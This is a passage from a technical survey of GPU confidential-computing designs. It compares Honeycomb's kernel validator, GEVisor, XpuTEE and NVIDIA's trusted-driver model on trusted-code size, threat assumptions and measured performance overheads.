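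These figures come from a software emulation run in Google Colab, an online programming service, without a Mali GPU. Python and C programs simulated the driver and the monitor, and ordinary files stood in for protected storage. The emulation rejected altered and outdated firmware in all 50 attempts of each kind. This shows that the signature and version checks work as written, but not that the monitor on a real device can control every way the driver might reach the MCU's memory.

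The published procedure would also need to accept firmware with the same version as the last one accepted. It requires a higher version, so a device that had accepted version 7 would reject the same firmware when it next started. Accepting an equal version would not allow a downgrade.

The other problem is that the procedure computes the digest before it copies the firmware to the MCU. If the driver can still write to the memory holding the package, it could use another CPU core to change the package between the two steps. The monitor could avoid this by copying the package into protected memory and then checking the copy, as MyTEE does with DMA instructions.

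The lock works best if the hardware can make the firmware's memory read-only. Without such hardware, FAARM checks the firmware again at the start of each secure session, but Hasan acknowledges that this cannot fully prevent tampering during a power cycle. The next step would be a test on a real chip, and Hasan suggests the Rockchip RK3588, which has a Mali GPU.

Genuine firmware can contain flaws even if it passes a reliable check. Google (2024) described how its Android security teams and Arm's engineers looked for vulnerabilities in Mali's driver and firmware and fixed those they found. That work preceded MOLE by about a year and addresses a different weakness. Protecting a confidential job requires both sound firmware and verification that the GPU is running it.

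## Checking GPU kernels and driver requests with validators

A validator checks a GPU kernel or driver request against fixed rules. A signature check like FAARM's works for firmware because the manufacturer can approve each version in advance, but it does not suit GPU kernels, which any user may write, or page table changes, which depend on the programs running at the time.

Checking often takes far less code than doing the work. To place a buffer, a driver has to find free pages, avoid fragmenting memory and serve several programs at once. A monitor that enforces isolation only has to look up who owns each page. Checking a compiler's output can likewise take far less code than compiling. Honeycomb (Mai et al.) puts AMD's compiler tools and driver for one GPU at two million lines of code each. Its validator, which checks the compiler's output, has 12,299 lines.

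A validator's size depends on how much it has to prove. A general-purpose theorem prover could handle more complicated GPU kernels, but Z3, a widely used one, has about 525,000 lines of code and occasional errors. A very simple validator would fail to recognise many safe GPU kernels as safe, and those kernels would then need extra checks while they run. Honeycomb's validator lies between these extremes and uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

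### How Honeycomb admits a GPU kernel

Honeycomb assumes that the attacker controls the driver, the operating system, the hypervisor and the compiler, and can also submit GPU kernels. A GPU kernel has to pass these steps before it runs:

1. The application asks to load the GPU kernel. A monitor in the application's CVM gives the validator the binary code and a list of preconditions, which are limits on the arguments, such as the highest address at which a buffer may start.
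2. The validator works out which addresses each memory instruction can reach if the preconditions hold.
3. If every address is permitted, the monitor copies the code to memory that the application cannot change and stores the preconditions.
4. When the application launches the GPU kernel, the monitor compares the actual arguments with the preconditions. If they hold, it adds the launch to the command queue, which the application cannot access.

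The validator checks the binary code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. They also do not have to trust whoever wrote the preconditions, because the proof fails if the preconditions are too loose. Preconditions that are too strict make the monitor reject some harmless launches.

AMD's SEV-SNP provides several privilege levels within a CVM. The monitor runs at the highest level, with the guest's Linux system and the application below it, so an attacker who takes over the guest cannot switch off the checks.

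### What the validator proves

Honeycomb divides an application's GPU address space into four regions. The private region holds the application's data, which its GPU kernels can read and change. The read-only region holds code, arguments and messages from other applications. The read-write region holds register values that the GPU has temporarily saved to memory, and a GPU kernel must not tamper with them. The protected region holds Honeycomb's records, which the application's GPU kernels cannot access.

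The validator enforces three rules. A GPU kernel must not read a register before setting it, since the register might contain another program's data. Every memory access must stay within the limits of its region. Every jump must lead to the start of a known block of instructions, which rules out self-modifying code and jumps to destinations computed at run time.

The memory rule requires the most analysis. Mai and colleagues illustrate it with a GPU kernel that fills an array with one value:

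```
fill(base, n, value):
    i = block × 256 + thread
    if i < n:
        base[i] = value
```

Each array element takes up four bytes, so a thread writes to the address

base + 4 × (block × 256 + thread).

The example launches 128 blocks of 256 threads. The block number therefore runs from 0 to 127 and the thread number from 0 to 255. The address rises with both, so the highest offset from the base is

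4 × (127 × 256 + 255) = 131,068.

The write at that offset covers four bytes and ends at base + 131,071. Suppose the private region covers addresses 0 to 1,048,575. All writes stay inside it if the base is at most 1,048,575 − 131,071 = 917,504, so this limit becomes the precondition. The published example leaves four more bytes to spare. At launch, the monitor accepts a base of 900,000 because the last write ends at 1,031,071. It rejects 950,000 because the last write could end at 1,081,071.

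This proof covers all 32,768 threads at once. It works because the address is a starting value plus fixed multiples of the block and thread numbers, both of which have known limits. The same method works for most ordinary loops, since a loop counter usually changes in fixed steps too.

The test `i < n` does not affect the bound because the validator ignores which branch a program takes. With this launch size, an application that fills only 1,000 elements must still leave room for 32,768. Ignoring branches can make the validator reject a safe GPU kernel, but it does not make it accept an unsafe one.

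Compiled code is harder to analyse than this example. The binary loads the block size of 256 from memory at run time, so the value is not in the code, and the method fails if a multiplier is unknown. The validator can treat the block size as a constant because it comes from the read-only region, which no validated GPU kernel can change. Compilers also split one 64-bit addition into two instructions, a pattern that the validator recognises. In one test program, the compiler had turned −1 − *x* into a single bitwise instruction that the validator could not interpret, so the researchers had to rewrite the expression.

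### An address that needs a run-time check

Now suppose the GPU kernel takes each position from a second array:

```
scatter(base, index, n, value):
    i = block × 256 + thread
    if i < n:
        k = index[i]
        base[k] = value
```

The write goes to `base + 4*k`, but `k` is part of the application's data, and the validator does not track what the data contains. If the base is 900,000 and `k` is 40,000, the write goes to address 1,060,000, which is outside the private region. The validator therefore rejects the GPU kernel.

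Honeycomb does not repair such code automatically. The developer has to add a check and submit the GPU kernel again. For example, the developer could limit *k* just before the write:

```
        k = min(max(k, 0), 32767)
```

The highest offset is again 131,068, so the earlier precondition is enough for the write. Reading the `index` array needs its own precondition. If `index` contains 40,000, the GPU kernel changes element 32,767 instead. The result may be wrong, but the write stays within the application's own memory.

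### What static analysis cannot decide

No method can decide for every possible program whether its memory accesses are safe. Honeycomb's validator also cannot analyze some cases that a larger one could, because Mai and colleagues deliberately kept it small. For example, it cannot track an array position that the program computes from a floating-point number. It can also reject a program that sets a value in one branch and uses it in a later branch with the same condition, even though the value is always set before it is used.

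Division and remainders cause similar difficulties. Some neural network code uses them to rearrange a matrix, and run-time checks would slow this code considerably because the operations are in frequently repeated loops. The researchers noticed that the compiler always produced much the same instructions for this code, so they programmed the validator to recognise the pattern.

Even a complete proof covers only the three rules. It does not show that the GPU kernel computes the right answer, finishes in reasonable time or hides its data from someone measuring how long it runs. A kernel that follows the rules may still be able to carry out a Rowhammer attack such as GPUBreach, because the attacker only needs repeated access to permitted addresses. Mai and colleagues leave this problem to separate defences.

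### The monitor beneath the driver

Even if every GPU kernel is validated, the driver could start the GPU in an unsafe state or give one application's pages to another. The second monitor, a small hypervisor beneath the driver's virtual machine, therefore intercepts every attempt by the driver to access the GPU's registers.

Mai and colleagues knew of no public specification for starting the AMD RX6900XT, so they recorded the start-up sequence on an ordinary machine and studied the driver's source code to work out which steps may follow one another. The monitor makes the driver keep to this order. In the process, the researchers found five security bugs in AMD's driver. Two gave hardware queues wrong settings, two switched queues on before all the settings were in place, and one accessed memory beyond the end of a hardware buffer. AMD's developers confirmed all five, and the fixes have been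 in Linux since version 5.19.

**Page ownership.** The driver sends changes to the GPU's page tables through the same route, so the monitor can inspect each change. It keeps an ownership record like Graviton's, but in software on the CPU, and rejects page aliasing. It also stops applications from mapping the page tables into their own memory, which would let them edit the tables.

Honeycomb does not let applications give their GPU kernels access to main memory or create their own DMA queues. All transferred data has to pass through a trusted GPU kernel that handles encryption on the GPU's side. The GPU needs random numbers to agree on a key, and Honeycomb derives them from the GPU's clock while a GPU kernel repeatedly reads memory.

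The driver still allocates memory, builds page tables and operates the hardware, while the monitors only check the results. By the rule given at the beginning, this makes it an untrusted driver.

#### Exchanging data without encryption

Validation also lets applications that distrust one another share plaintext data in GPU memory. The shared buffer lies in the sender's protected region and the receiver's read-only region. A trusted function copies the message into the buffer, and neither application's GPU kernels can alter it there. Without this guarantee, the applications would have to encrypt the data and pass it through main memory.

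Mai and colleagues tested this with two programs that a self-driving car might use, one to receive video and the other to detect edges. Processing one 4K frame took 0.68 milliseconds with direct sharing and 18.6 milliseconds with an encrypted buffer in main memory. In a simpler test that sent messages back and forth, direct sharing was up to 529 times faster.

### How well Honeycomb performed

The researchers tested 23 applications on an RX6900XT GPU with 16 GB of memory. Nineteen came from a standard set of scientific programs. The others were an edge detector, the image-recognition network ResNet18, the language model BERT, and NanoGPT, a program for training small language models.

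BERT took 2% longer than on an ordinary system and NanoGPT showed no slowdown, though the paper's summary gives a slowdown of about 2% for both. These programs spend most of their time multiplying matrices, with very regular memory accesses. The validator could prove the matrix multiplication code safe without any run-time checks, so the GPU ran that code unchanged.

Results for the other programs varied more, from 11% faster to 27% slower. Some programs ran faster because Honeycomb's prototype uses a simpler driver. The edge detector slowed down the most because this driver copies large blocks of data less efficiently. Encryption was the main source of overhead for a graph-search program that moved data 108,000 times, 400 bytes at a time, and raised its running time from 9.8 to 14.0 seconds.

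In one scientific program, a single run-time check inside a loop caused most of a 19% slowdown. Moving the check to the outer loop removed this overhead, because checking only the first and last positions was enough. Developers cannot rely on this improvement, however, because the validator could not yet verify that the two versions were equally safe.

Validation was quick, taking up to about 30 milliseconds for each of the 149 GPU kernels and 162 milliseconds in total for NanoGPT's. It happens only once, when an application loads, but every launch also takes longer. Launching an empty GPU kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13, which matters most for programs with many short GPU kernels.

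**Work for developers.** The 23 applications contain about 11,300 memory instructions and needed 107 run-time checks. BERT, ResNet18 and the edge detector needed none. NanoGPT needed 44, in sorting code that accounts for less than 0.02% of its running time. NanoGPT also needed 1,529 preconditions, but a script could generate them because most only require a matrix to fit in the private region. Changing PyTorch to use the validated GPU kernels was harder, and the researchers modified the runtime instead.

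**Trusted code.** Honeycomb has about 82,000 lines of trusted code, compared with 1.5 million for the relevant parts of Linux and AMD's kernel driver. The claim that its TCB is 18 times smaller comes from this comparison, which leaves out AMD's runtime. Users of an ordinary system also have to trust that runtime, and including its roughly 400,000 lines would raise the ratio to about 23. More than 50,000 of Honeycomb's lines belong to the runtime of Rust, the programming language it is written in.

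In their survey, Wang and colleagues criticise both Honeycomb and Cronus for adding privileged code. Honeycomb's validator and first monitor together add about 22,000 lines at the highest privilege level in the CVM. The validator seems well suited to a lower privilege level, since it only has to read a program and return a verdict, but the guest must not be able to alter that verdict.

### What Honeycomb assumes

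Honeycomb requires a trusted path to the GPU. The path must guarantee that the second monitor's commands reach the real GPU and that no other software or device can write to the GPU's registers. Mai and colleagues name AMD's SEV-TIO, the CPU support for direct device access described earlier, as one way to provide this path.

On a server without such support, the monitor can start before any untrusted software and take control of the hardware that routes traffic to the GPU. It then blocks other devices from contacting the GPU directly. In that case, users also have to trust the firmware that starts the machine, and the server needs a way to detect physical tampering. With either method, users must know how the hardware is connected, including which slot contains the GPU.

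The prototype ran the driver's virtual machine without SEV-SNP, so the host could have altered the second monitor. The experiments therefore measured the speed of the checks but did not test whether they would withstand a hostile host.

Honeycomb also relies on AMD's hardware to check the GPU firmware's signature, so the monitor forwards whatever firmware the driver supplies. On a GPU without that check, such as the Mali GPUs that MOLE attacked, malicious firmware could bypass both monitors.

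Honeycomb assumes that an attacker cannot read or change the GPU's memory directly. It supports only discrete GPUs and does not defend against side channels or denial of service.

### GEVisor: checking memory accesses

Honeycomb was designed for CVMs. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) presents a design for Intel SGX. The application and the main part of the GPU runtime run in an SGX enclave and are trusted, while the driver stays in the ordinary operating system and is untrusted. GEVisor is a hypervisor of about 3,800 lines that runs beneath the operating system, and the design needs no new CPU or GPU hardware.

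GEVisor does not examine GPU kernels. It controls which software on the CPU can use the memory through which the enclave and the GPU communicate:

1. The runtime in the enclave tells GEVisor where its command and transfer buffers are.
2. GEVisor looks up their physical addresses itself, since the operating system could give false ones, and records which enclave owns them.
3. While the enclave is running, only the processor cores that run it can access these buffers.
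4. When the enclave pauses, for example to request a service from the operating system, GEVisor withdraws access, because the same core may run untrusted code next.

A second table records which enclave owns each GPU context, the set of memory and queues that the driver creates for one program. GEVisor uses this table to block the driver's attempts to access another program's GPU memory. Honeycomb's monitor interprets each change to the GPU's page tables, whereas GEVisor checks access to the pages of main memory that correspond to a GPU context. GEVisor's protection against page aliasing therefore seems to depend on every relevant part of GPU memory having corresponding pages in main memory.

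The transfer buffers contain plaintext. This avoids the overhead of encryption, but an attacker who attaches a device to the PCIe bus can read everything. Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model and trust the firmware of the computer and the GPU.

#### A proof of the hypervisor

GEVisor is small enough for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. Wu and colleagues proved that their design keeps the enclave's GPU traffic confidential and intact. The proof takes two runs that look the same to a malicious driver at the start and shows that they still look the same after GEVisor handles a request, so the request reveals nothing that would distinguish them.

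The researchers then checked the actual code with CBMC, a tool that explores a program's possible executions up to a fixed length. CBMC could not handle the loops that look up physical addresses, so they reviewed those by hand. This exception matters because an error in those loops could make GEVisor protect the wrong memory.

#### What GEVisor costs

Wu and colleagues report that GEVisor adds an average overhead of 13.1% for nine image-recognition networks and 18% for a set of general GPU programs. The baseline already runs inside an SGX enclave, although the paper's summary describes it as native GPU computation, so the total overhead is higher. The VGG-16 network took 51 seconds without protection, 69 seconds in an enclave and 78 seconds with GEVisor added. Judging by the published times for all nine networks, SGX and GEVisor together added about 55% on average.

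Sharing the GPU also slowed programs down. When two enclaves ran at the same time, programs took about 52% longer than two unprotected programs did, mainly because the GPU had to switch contexts frequently.

### XpuTEE: a similar layer for TDX and SGX

XpuTEE, published in 2025, also works with unmodified GPUs. Wang and colleagues classify it as a TEE that excludes the accelerator driver and in which SGX or TDX protects the workload. The prototype used an NVIDIA RTX 3080, a consumer GPU without a confidential mode.

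XpuTEE adds about 6,000 lines of trusted code in VMX root, Intel's processor mode for hypervisors, where GEVisor also runs. According to the survey, trusted CPU software in designs of this kind controls the path between the TEE and the GPU. The survey does not list the individual rules that XpuTEE applies to the driver's requests, so its classification alone does not show how XpuTEE prevents page aliasing. The survey reports that XpuTEE encrypts neither the PCIe bus nor the GPU's memory, which leaves both open to physical attacks.

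| | Honeycomb | GEVisor | XpuTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the driver | Separate virtual machine | Ordinary operating system | Outside the TEE |
| Trusted checking code | A monitor in the CVM and another beneath the driver | Hypervisor | Hypervisor-level code |
| What it checks | GPU kernels, launches, start-up and page ownership | CPU access to buffers, registers and GPU contexts | Access to the GPU; detailed rules not given in the survey |
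| Data on the PCIe bus | Encrypted | Plaintext | Not encrypted |

### When the validator or its rules are wrong

A validator can fail because it has a bug. Suppose Honeycomb's validator misread the block size in the array example as 128 instead of 256. It would calculate a highest offset of 66,044 and accept any base up to 982,528. The GPU kernel could then write as far as address 1,113,599, which is 65,024 bytes beyond the end of the private region.

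The next region contains saved register values. An attacker who changed them could make a later instruction use an address that the validator had not checked. The attacker might then reach the protected region, where the prototype places all applications' message buffers and the random data used to generate the encryption keys. Other applications' private data would probably remain safe, because the GPU's page tables still separate it. Some cheap GPUs, such as the Raspberry Pi's, lack this hardware protection, so the validator would be the only barrier.

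Mai and colleagues describe their analysis as sound, meaning that whatever it proves safe is safe in every execution. This claim applies to the method, and they did not formally verify the 12,299 lines of code that implement it. The parts that recognise compiler patterns seem most likely to contain mistakes, because they must infer what a group of instructions does. The evidence for GEVisor's code is stronger, except for the loops that its researchers checked by hand.

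The rules can also be incomplete. Even a perfect check of GPU kernels would not protect a program's data if another application could create its own DMA queue and have the copy engine fetch that data. Honeycomb has a rule against this, but its designers could only write rules for features they knew about. Formal verification does not solve this problem. Wu and colleagues modelled only the hardware features that they considered relevant to GEVisor's security, so their proof does not cover any others.

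Honeycomb reduces the risk during start-up by allowing only known steps, so an unfamiliar command usually causes a failure rather than a leak. But an allowed command might have an undocumented effect. The researchers also based the rules on the driver's recorded behaviour, so they could have copied a mistake from it. The five bugs they found show that the driver's normal behaviour was not always safe.

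Voltage and frequency settings may be another gap, since Mai and colleagues do not mention a rule for them.

An operator can correct a validator with a software update, whereas a flaw in a GPU's circuits may remain until the next hardware generation. Users then have to reject the old validator's measurements, as they do after a driver update. The new validator also has to check every GPU kernel again, including those the old one accepted.

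## How the models compare in trusted code, speed and deployment

Shims, validators and split drivers all add trusted code to keep a larger driver out of the TCB, and designers disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 put the driver inside a CPU TEE, 19 leave it outside, and nine do not rely on a CPU TEE.

Among designs for discrete accelerators, which are typical of data centres, 14 leave the driver outside the trusted code and 12 include it. Among designs for accelerators on the same chip as the CPU, five leave it out and 11 include it. Research designs are split almost evenly overall, but all four industry designs in the survey, including NVIDIA's H100, include the driver.

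### How much code each model adds

NVIDIA's open kernel driver has about 1.4 million lines of code. Wang and colleagues counted 9,612 lines in functions that support confidential computing, or 0.7% of the total. Attestation accounts for 3,070 of these lines, access control for 2,547 and encryption for 2,456. The rest includes code for handling faults and status flags.

The 9,612 lines NVIDIA had to add are only part of the driver code the user has to trust. The rest of the driver runs with the same privileges and includes the code that manages page tables, so a flaw there can also expose the workload. AMD's kernel driver is larger, at about 5 million lines, and the main parts of ROCm, AMD's compiler and runtime software, add another 10 million. CUDA has no comparable figure because it is closed source.

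The next table separates the code that each design adds from the existing code it relies on. The figures are rounded totals from the survey, except those for Glider and GEVisor, which come from their designers.

| System | Driver | Code added for protection (lines) | Existing trusted code it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Trusted | 9,612 | Rest of the driver (1.4 million), CUDA, guest operating system, TDX module (35,000), firmware |
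| ACAI | Trusted | 2,000 | The driver, Realm Management Monitor (33,000), firmware monitor (500,000) |
| Cronus | Trusted | 6,400 | Driver of the device in use, secure hypervisor (35,000), firmware monitor (500,000) |
| Glider (Radeon) | Partially trusted | No separate count; 36,000 of 55,000 driver lines stay trusted | Operating system |
| AvaGPU | Partially trusted | 7,400 | Secure hypervisor (35,000), firmware monitor (500,000) |
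| MyTEE | Partially trusted | 3,500 | Secure hypervisor (35,000), firmware monitor (500,000) |
| StrongBox | Untrusted | 1,200 | Firmware monitor (500,000) |
| CAGE | Untrusted | 1,300 | Realm Management Monitor (33,000), firmware monitor (500,000) |
| Honeycomb | Untrusted | 31,500 | AMD's CPU firmware, Rust runtime (about 50,000) |
| GEVisor | Untrusted | 3,800 | SGX, GPU runtime in the enclave |
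| XpuTEE | Untrusted | 6,000 | TDX or SGX |
| Graviton | Untrusted | No count; changes are inside the GPU | SGX, GPU runtime in the enclave |

Line counts vary with what is included and which version of Linux is measured. Mai and colleagues counted 82,000 trusted lines for Honeycomb because they included the Rust runtime, which the survey leaves out. In the GEVisor paper, Wu (2023) puts AMD's driver at 1.79 million lines in Linux 5.9, whereas the survey's figure of 5 million is for Linux 6.16.

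Growth may explain that gap, but it cannot explain the one for nouveau, the open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Wu gives 209,000 lines, while the survey gives only about 100,000 for a later version of Linux. The two counts must cover different files or use different counting methods.

The survey's table of trusted system code can also mislead because it leaves out most guest software. Its entry for the H100 includes the TDX module and some firmware but not the driver. StrongBox's entry includes the 500,000-line monitor. A reader who compared only these entries would conclude that the H100 needs less trusted code than StrongBox.

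### What line counts leave out

Outsiders cannot count the lines of code in closed firmware. The survey names the firmware behind SGX, TDX and SEV, and the controllers inside GPUs, but gives no sizes for most of them. Designs such as Graviton and ITX therefore seem to add no code, even though Graviton's command processor has to check every page mapping. Moving a task from the driver to the GPU's firmware lowers the published line count, but users may still rely on as much code as before.

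A line count also doesn't measure how privileged the code is. A flaw in NVIDIA's driver exposes the CVM it runs in, while a flaw in Arm's firmware monitor can expose every protected program on the machine. Wang and colleagues point out that StrongBox, MyTEE, ACAI and CAGE each add more than 1,000 lines to this monitor, and they recommend moving such code to less privileged parts of the system.

Portal, a 2025 design for Arm GPUs, adds about 100 lines of code to the firmware monitor, 800 to the Realm Management Monitor and another 800 to ordinary realms. It also relies on a CVM with 26 million lines of software, so although it reduces the most privileged code, its TCB as a whole is still large.

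The largest error comes from leaving out code that designers wrongly believe to be harmless, such as the Mali firmware that MOLE attacked. Lu and colleagues counted 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, far more than any shim in the table has.

Line counts are most useful for comparing two designs that run on the same platform at the same privilege level and make the same assumptions about firmware. StrongBox and its revised version meet these conditions fairly well, but StrongBox and the H100 do not.

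### How much NVIDIA's confidential mode slows a GPU

Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third of throughput, the work a system completes per second. Three studies of the H100 used quite different workloads. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog) timed individual operations and trained six image-recognition networks. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) switched one GPU repeatedly between three language models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a confidential server rented from Google Cloud by sending it requests at a fixed rate.

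The table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput, which required converting two of the published results. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, which equals a loss of 31–41% with it. The Google Cloud study reports drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates them as a share of the confidential result. Its raw numbers give losses of 15.0% and 17.5% of normal throughput.

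| GPU | Workload | Throughput lost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Intel host | Training six image-recognition networks, batches of 64 | 24% on average | Yang and colleagues |
| H100, Intel host | The same networks, batches of 1,024 | 7.3% on average | Yang and colleagues |
| H100, AMD host on Azure | Llama2 7B in vLLM, several batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
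| H100 | Switching between three models of 7–8 billion parameters | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| H100, Google Cloud | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, Google Cloud | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B in vLLM, 128 simultaneous requests, default settings | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | The same test with one setting changed | 9% | Yin and Wang |
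| B200 | Qwen3-8B in standard SGLang, 16–64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B in modified SGLang, 1–32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, 32 simultaneous requests | 1.5% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |
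| Eight B200s | Training two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 10–13% | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* |

vLLM and SGLang are programs that serve language models to many users at once. A batch is the group of inputs that the GPU processes together.

A confidential server can reach its limit at a lower load than a normal one, which an average loss may not show. In the Google Cloud tests, the confidential server running Qwen3 reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. The normal server's throughput kept rising until 40 requests were in progress, when it reached 1.01 per second. The researchers suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity at first. They had disabled Secure Boot, so their results measure speed on a server that was not fully secured.

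### Where the time goes

The GPU computes at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yang and colleagues found that GPU kernels took 0.48% longer on average when they used data already in GPU memory. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed.

Moving data is much slower. Copies took 5.8 times as long on the H100, and the B300 received data from the CVM at 11.3 GB per second instead of 55.5. The CPU has to encrypt everything in software, and copies from one program mostly run one at a time even if the program issues them in parallel. Larger batches reduce the relative slowdown because the GPU does more work for each transfer.

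Automatic page movement between CPU and GPU slows down the most in confidential mode. GPU kernels that relied on it took 5.3 times as long on average as those with data already in place when confidential mode was off, and 189 times as long when it was on, because each missing page had to cross the encrypted connection while the GPU kernel waited.

**Serving software.** vLLM normally fetches the latest output from the GPU while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the fetch blocks the program, and trying to overlap the two tasks wastes time. Yin and Wang turned this feature off, which raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected GPU reached 4,153 with the feature off and 4,522 with it on, so confidential mode itself reduced throughput by only about 1%, and most of the remaining gap came from losing the overlap. The SGLang modifications instead let a separate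 thread wait for the fetch, which nearly eliminated the slowdown on a single GPU.

The two Blackwell studies disagree about how much launching GPU kernels slows programs down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that each launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. A test program that made about 181 launches per step ran 2.4 times slower. When it combined them into one CUDA graph, a recorded sequence that the GPU can run after a single command, it ran only 4% slower. Yin and Wang ruled out launches as the main cause of the slowdown in their own test and traced almost all of it to small copies into newly allocated memory, which took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32.

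The studies used different models and software, so both explanations may be correct. A deployer would have to profile their own application to find out which one applies. Both studies come from people who work for confidential computing companies, which have a commercial interest in the comparison.

**Loading models.** Slow transfers explain the large loss when a GPU keeps switching models, but better software could reduce that loss. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300. Copying the model through eight separate GPU contexts prepared in advance took 8.4 seconds.

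Encrypting NVLink, which connects the GPUs, reduced the bandwidth of large copies between B200s by about 11% and raised the delay of small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. This accounts for the 10–13% loss in training, where the GPUs constantly exchange results. Serving a model on four GPUs instead of eight reduced that traffic and kept 94% of the throughput.

Faster GPUs can increase the relative loss. The same vLLM workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300, because the B300 finished its computation sooner but the transfers took just as long.

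### Encryption costs and driver trust

Most of this overhead would remain if NVIDIA removed the driver from the TCB, because prompts and weights would still have to be encrypted before crossing a bus that the host can observe. Graviton excludes the driver from its TCB, but encryption still caused most of its 17–33% overhead. Direct device access with TDISP would remove much of the transfer overhead, but users would still have to trust the whole driver.

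Each launch also takes a similar amount of extra time across the models: about 12 microseconds on the B200, 9 in Graviton's emulation and 12 in Honeycomb. The match is partly a coincidence, since these systems have little hardware in common. Still, it gives no reason to expect an untrusted driver to slow launches much more than a trusted one does.

How often a design has to encrypt data matters more, which helps explain why StrongBox's overhead of 5–15% exceeded CAGE's average of 2.45%.

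Some differences in speed come from how a design handles the driver. Preemption caused most of AvaGPU's 16% overhead, whereas GR-T gained speed by skipping most of the driver's work. These figures can't be used to rank the models by speed, because the prototypes ran different programs on different hardware, and several of them emulated features that no chip had yet.

### What each model asks of a deployer

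| Model | Hardware | Driver and runtime | Applications | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted driver in a CVM (NVIDIA) | CPU with CVM support; Hopper or Blackwell GPU | NVIDIA's standard software | No changes, but tuning helps | NVIDIA for firmware and attestation |
| Split driver (AvaGPU) | Existing Arm board | Large changes | Developers recompile every GPU kernel | Whoever controls the secure world's software |
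| Recorded session (GR-T) | Existing Arm device | Modified driver in the cloud | Fixed sequence of GPU jobs | Device maker and a recording service |
| Isolation in the GPU (Graviton, ITX) | New GPU or accelerator | Modified driver or runtime | Ordinary programs for Graviton; programs compiled in advance for ITX | Accelerator manufacturer |
| CPU-side shim (StrongBox, CAGE) | Existing Arm device for StrongBox; CCA for CAGE | Small driver changes | Calls to the TEE and preparation of protected data | Whoever controls the firmware monitor |
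| Validator (Honeycomb) | CPU with SEV-SNP; trusted path to the GPU | New runtime and simpler driver | Run-time checks in some GPU kernels | Server operator; GPU maker's documentation would help |

Few research designs are easy to move to another platform. According to the survey, 40 of the 51 designs support a single CPU architecture, 43 support a single type of accelerator, and only 12 have published their source code.

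Wang and colleagues advise cloud providers to add protection to the CPU's security software and firmware rather than change hardware. They also observe that designers usually cannot modify the firmware in clouds with Intel and AMD processors. For these providers, a practical design would probably have to work at the hypervisor level, as XpuTEE and GEVisor do.

NVIDIA's model requires the least from application developers, but tenants who use several GPUs depend on host software that single-GPU tenants do not need. A tenant on an eight-GPU B300 server can have one, two, four or eight GPUs, in fixed groups, and the host's Fabric Manager sets up the NVLink connections for each group. Yin and Wang point out that the tenant can see whether these connections work but cannot use attestation to verify the Fabric Manager or its routing tables.

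The confidential H100 instances that *Confidential LLM Inference* examined also did not support direct transfers between GPUs in different servers. When a model spanned several servers, data had to pass through the CPU at about 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential mode.

As of late 2026, the trusted driver is the only model in commercial use for GPUs. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s in 2025, and the Google Cloud tests show that Google's service was still running in 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell products also support confidential computing, although both Blackwell studies used dedicated servers rather than a public cloud. The split drivers, shims, validators and Graviton remain research prototypes, and ITX reached only experimental chips.

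A deployer with a small model can avoid the GPU driver by running the model on a protected CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* compared the rental cost of running Llama2 7B under Intel TDX and on a confidential H100. With short inputs, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token for small batches, and the CPU stayed cheaper until the batch size reached 128. With longer inputs, the GPU became cheaper at much smaller batch sizes.
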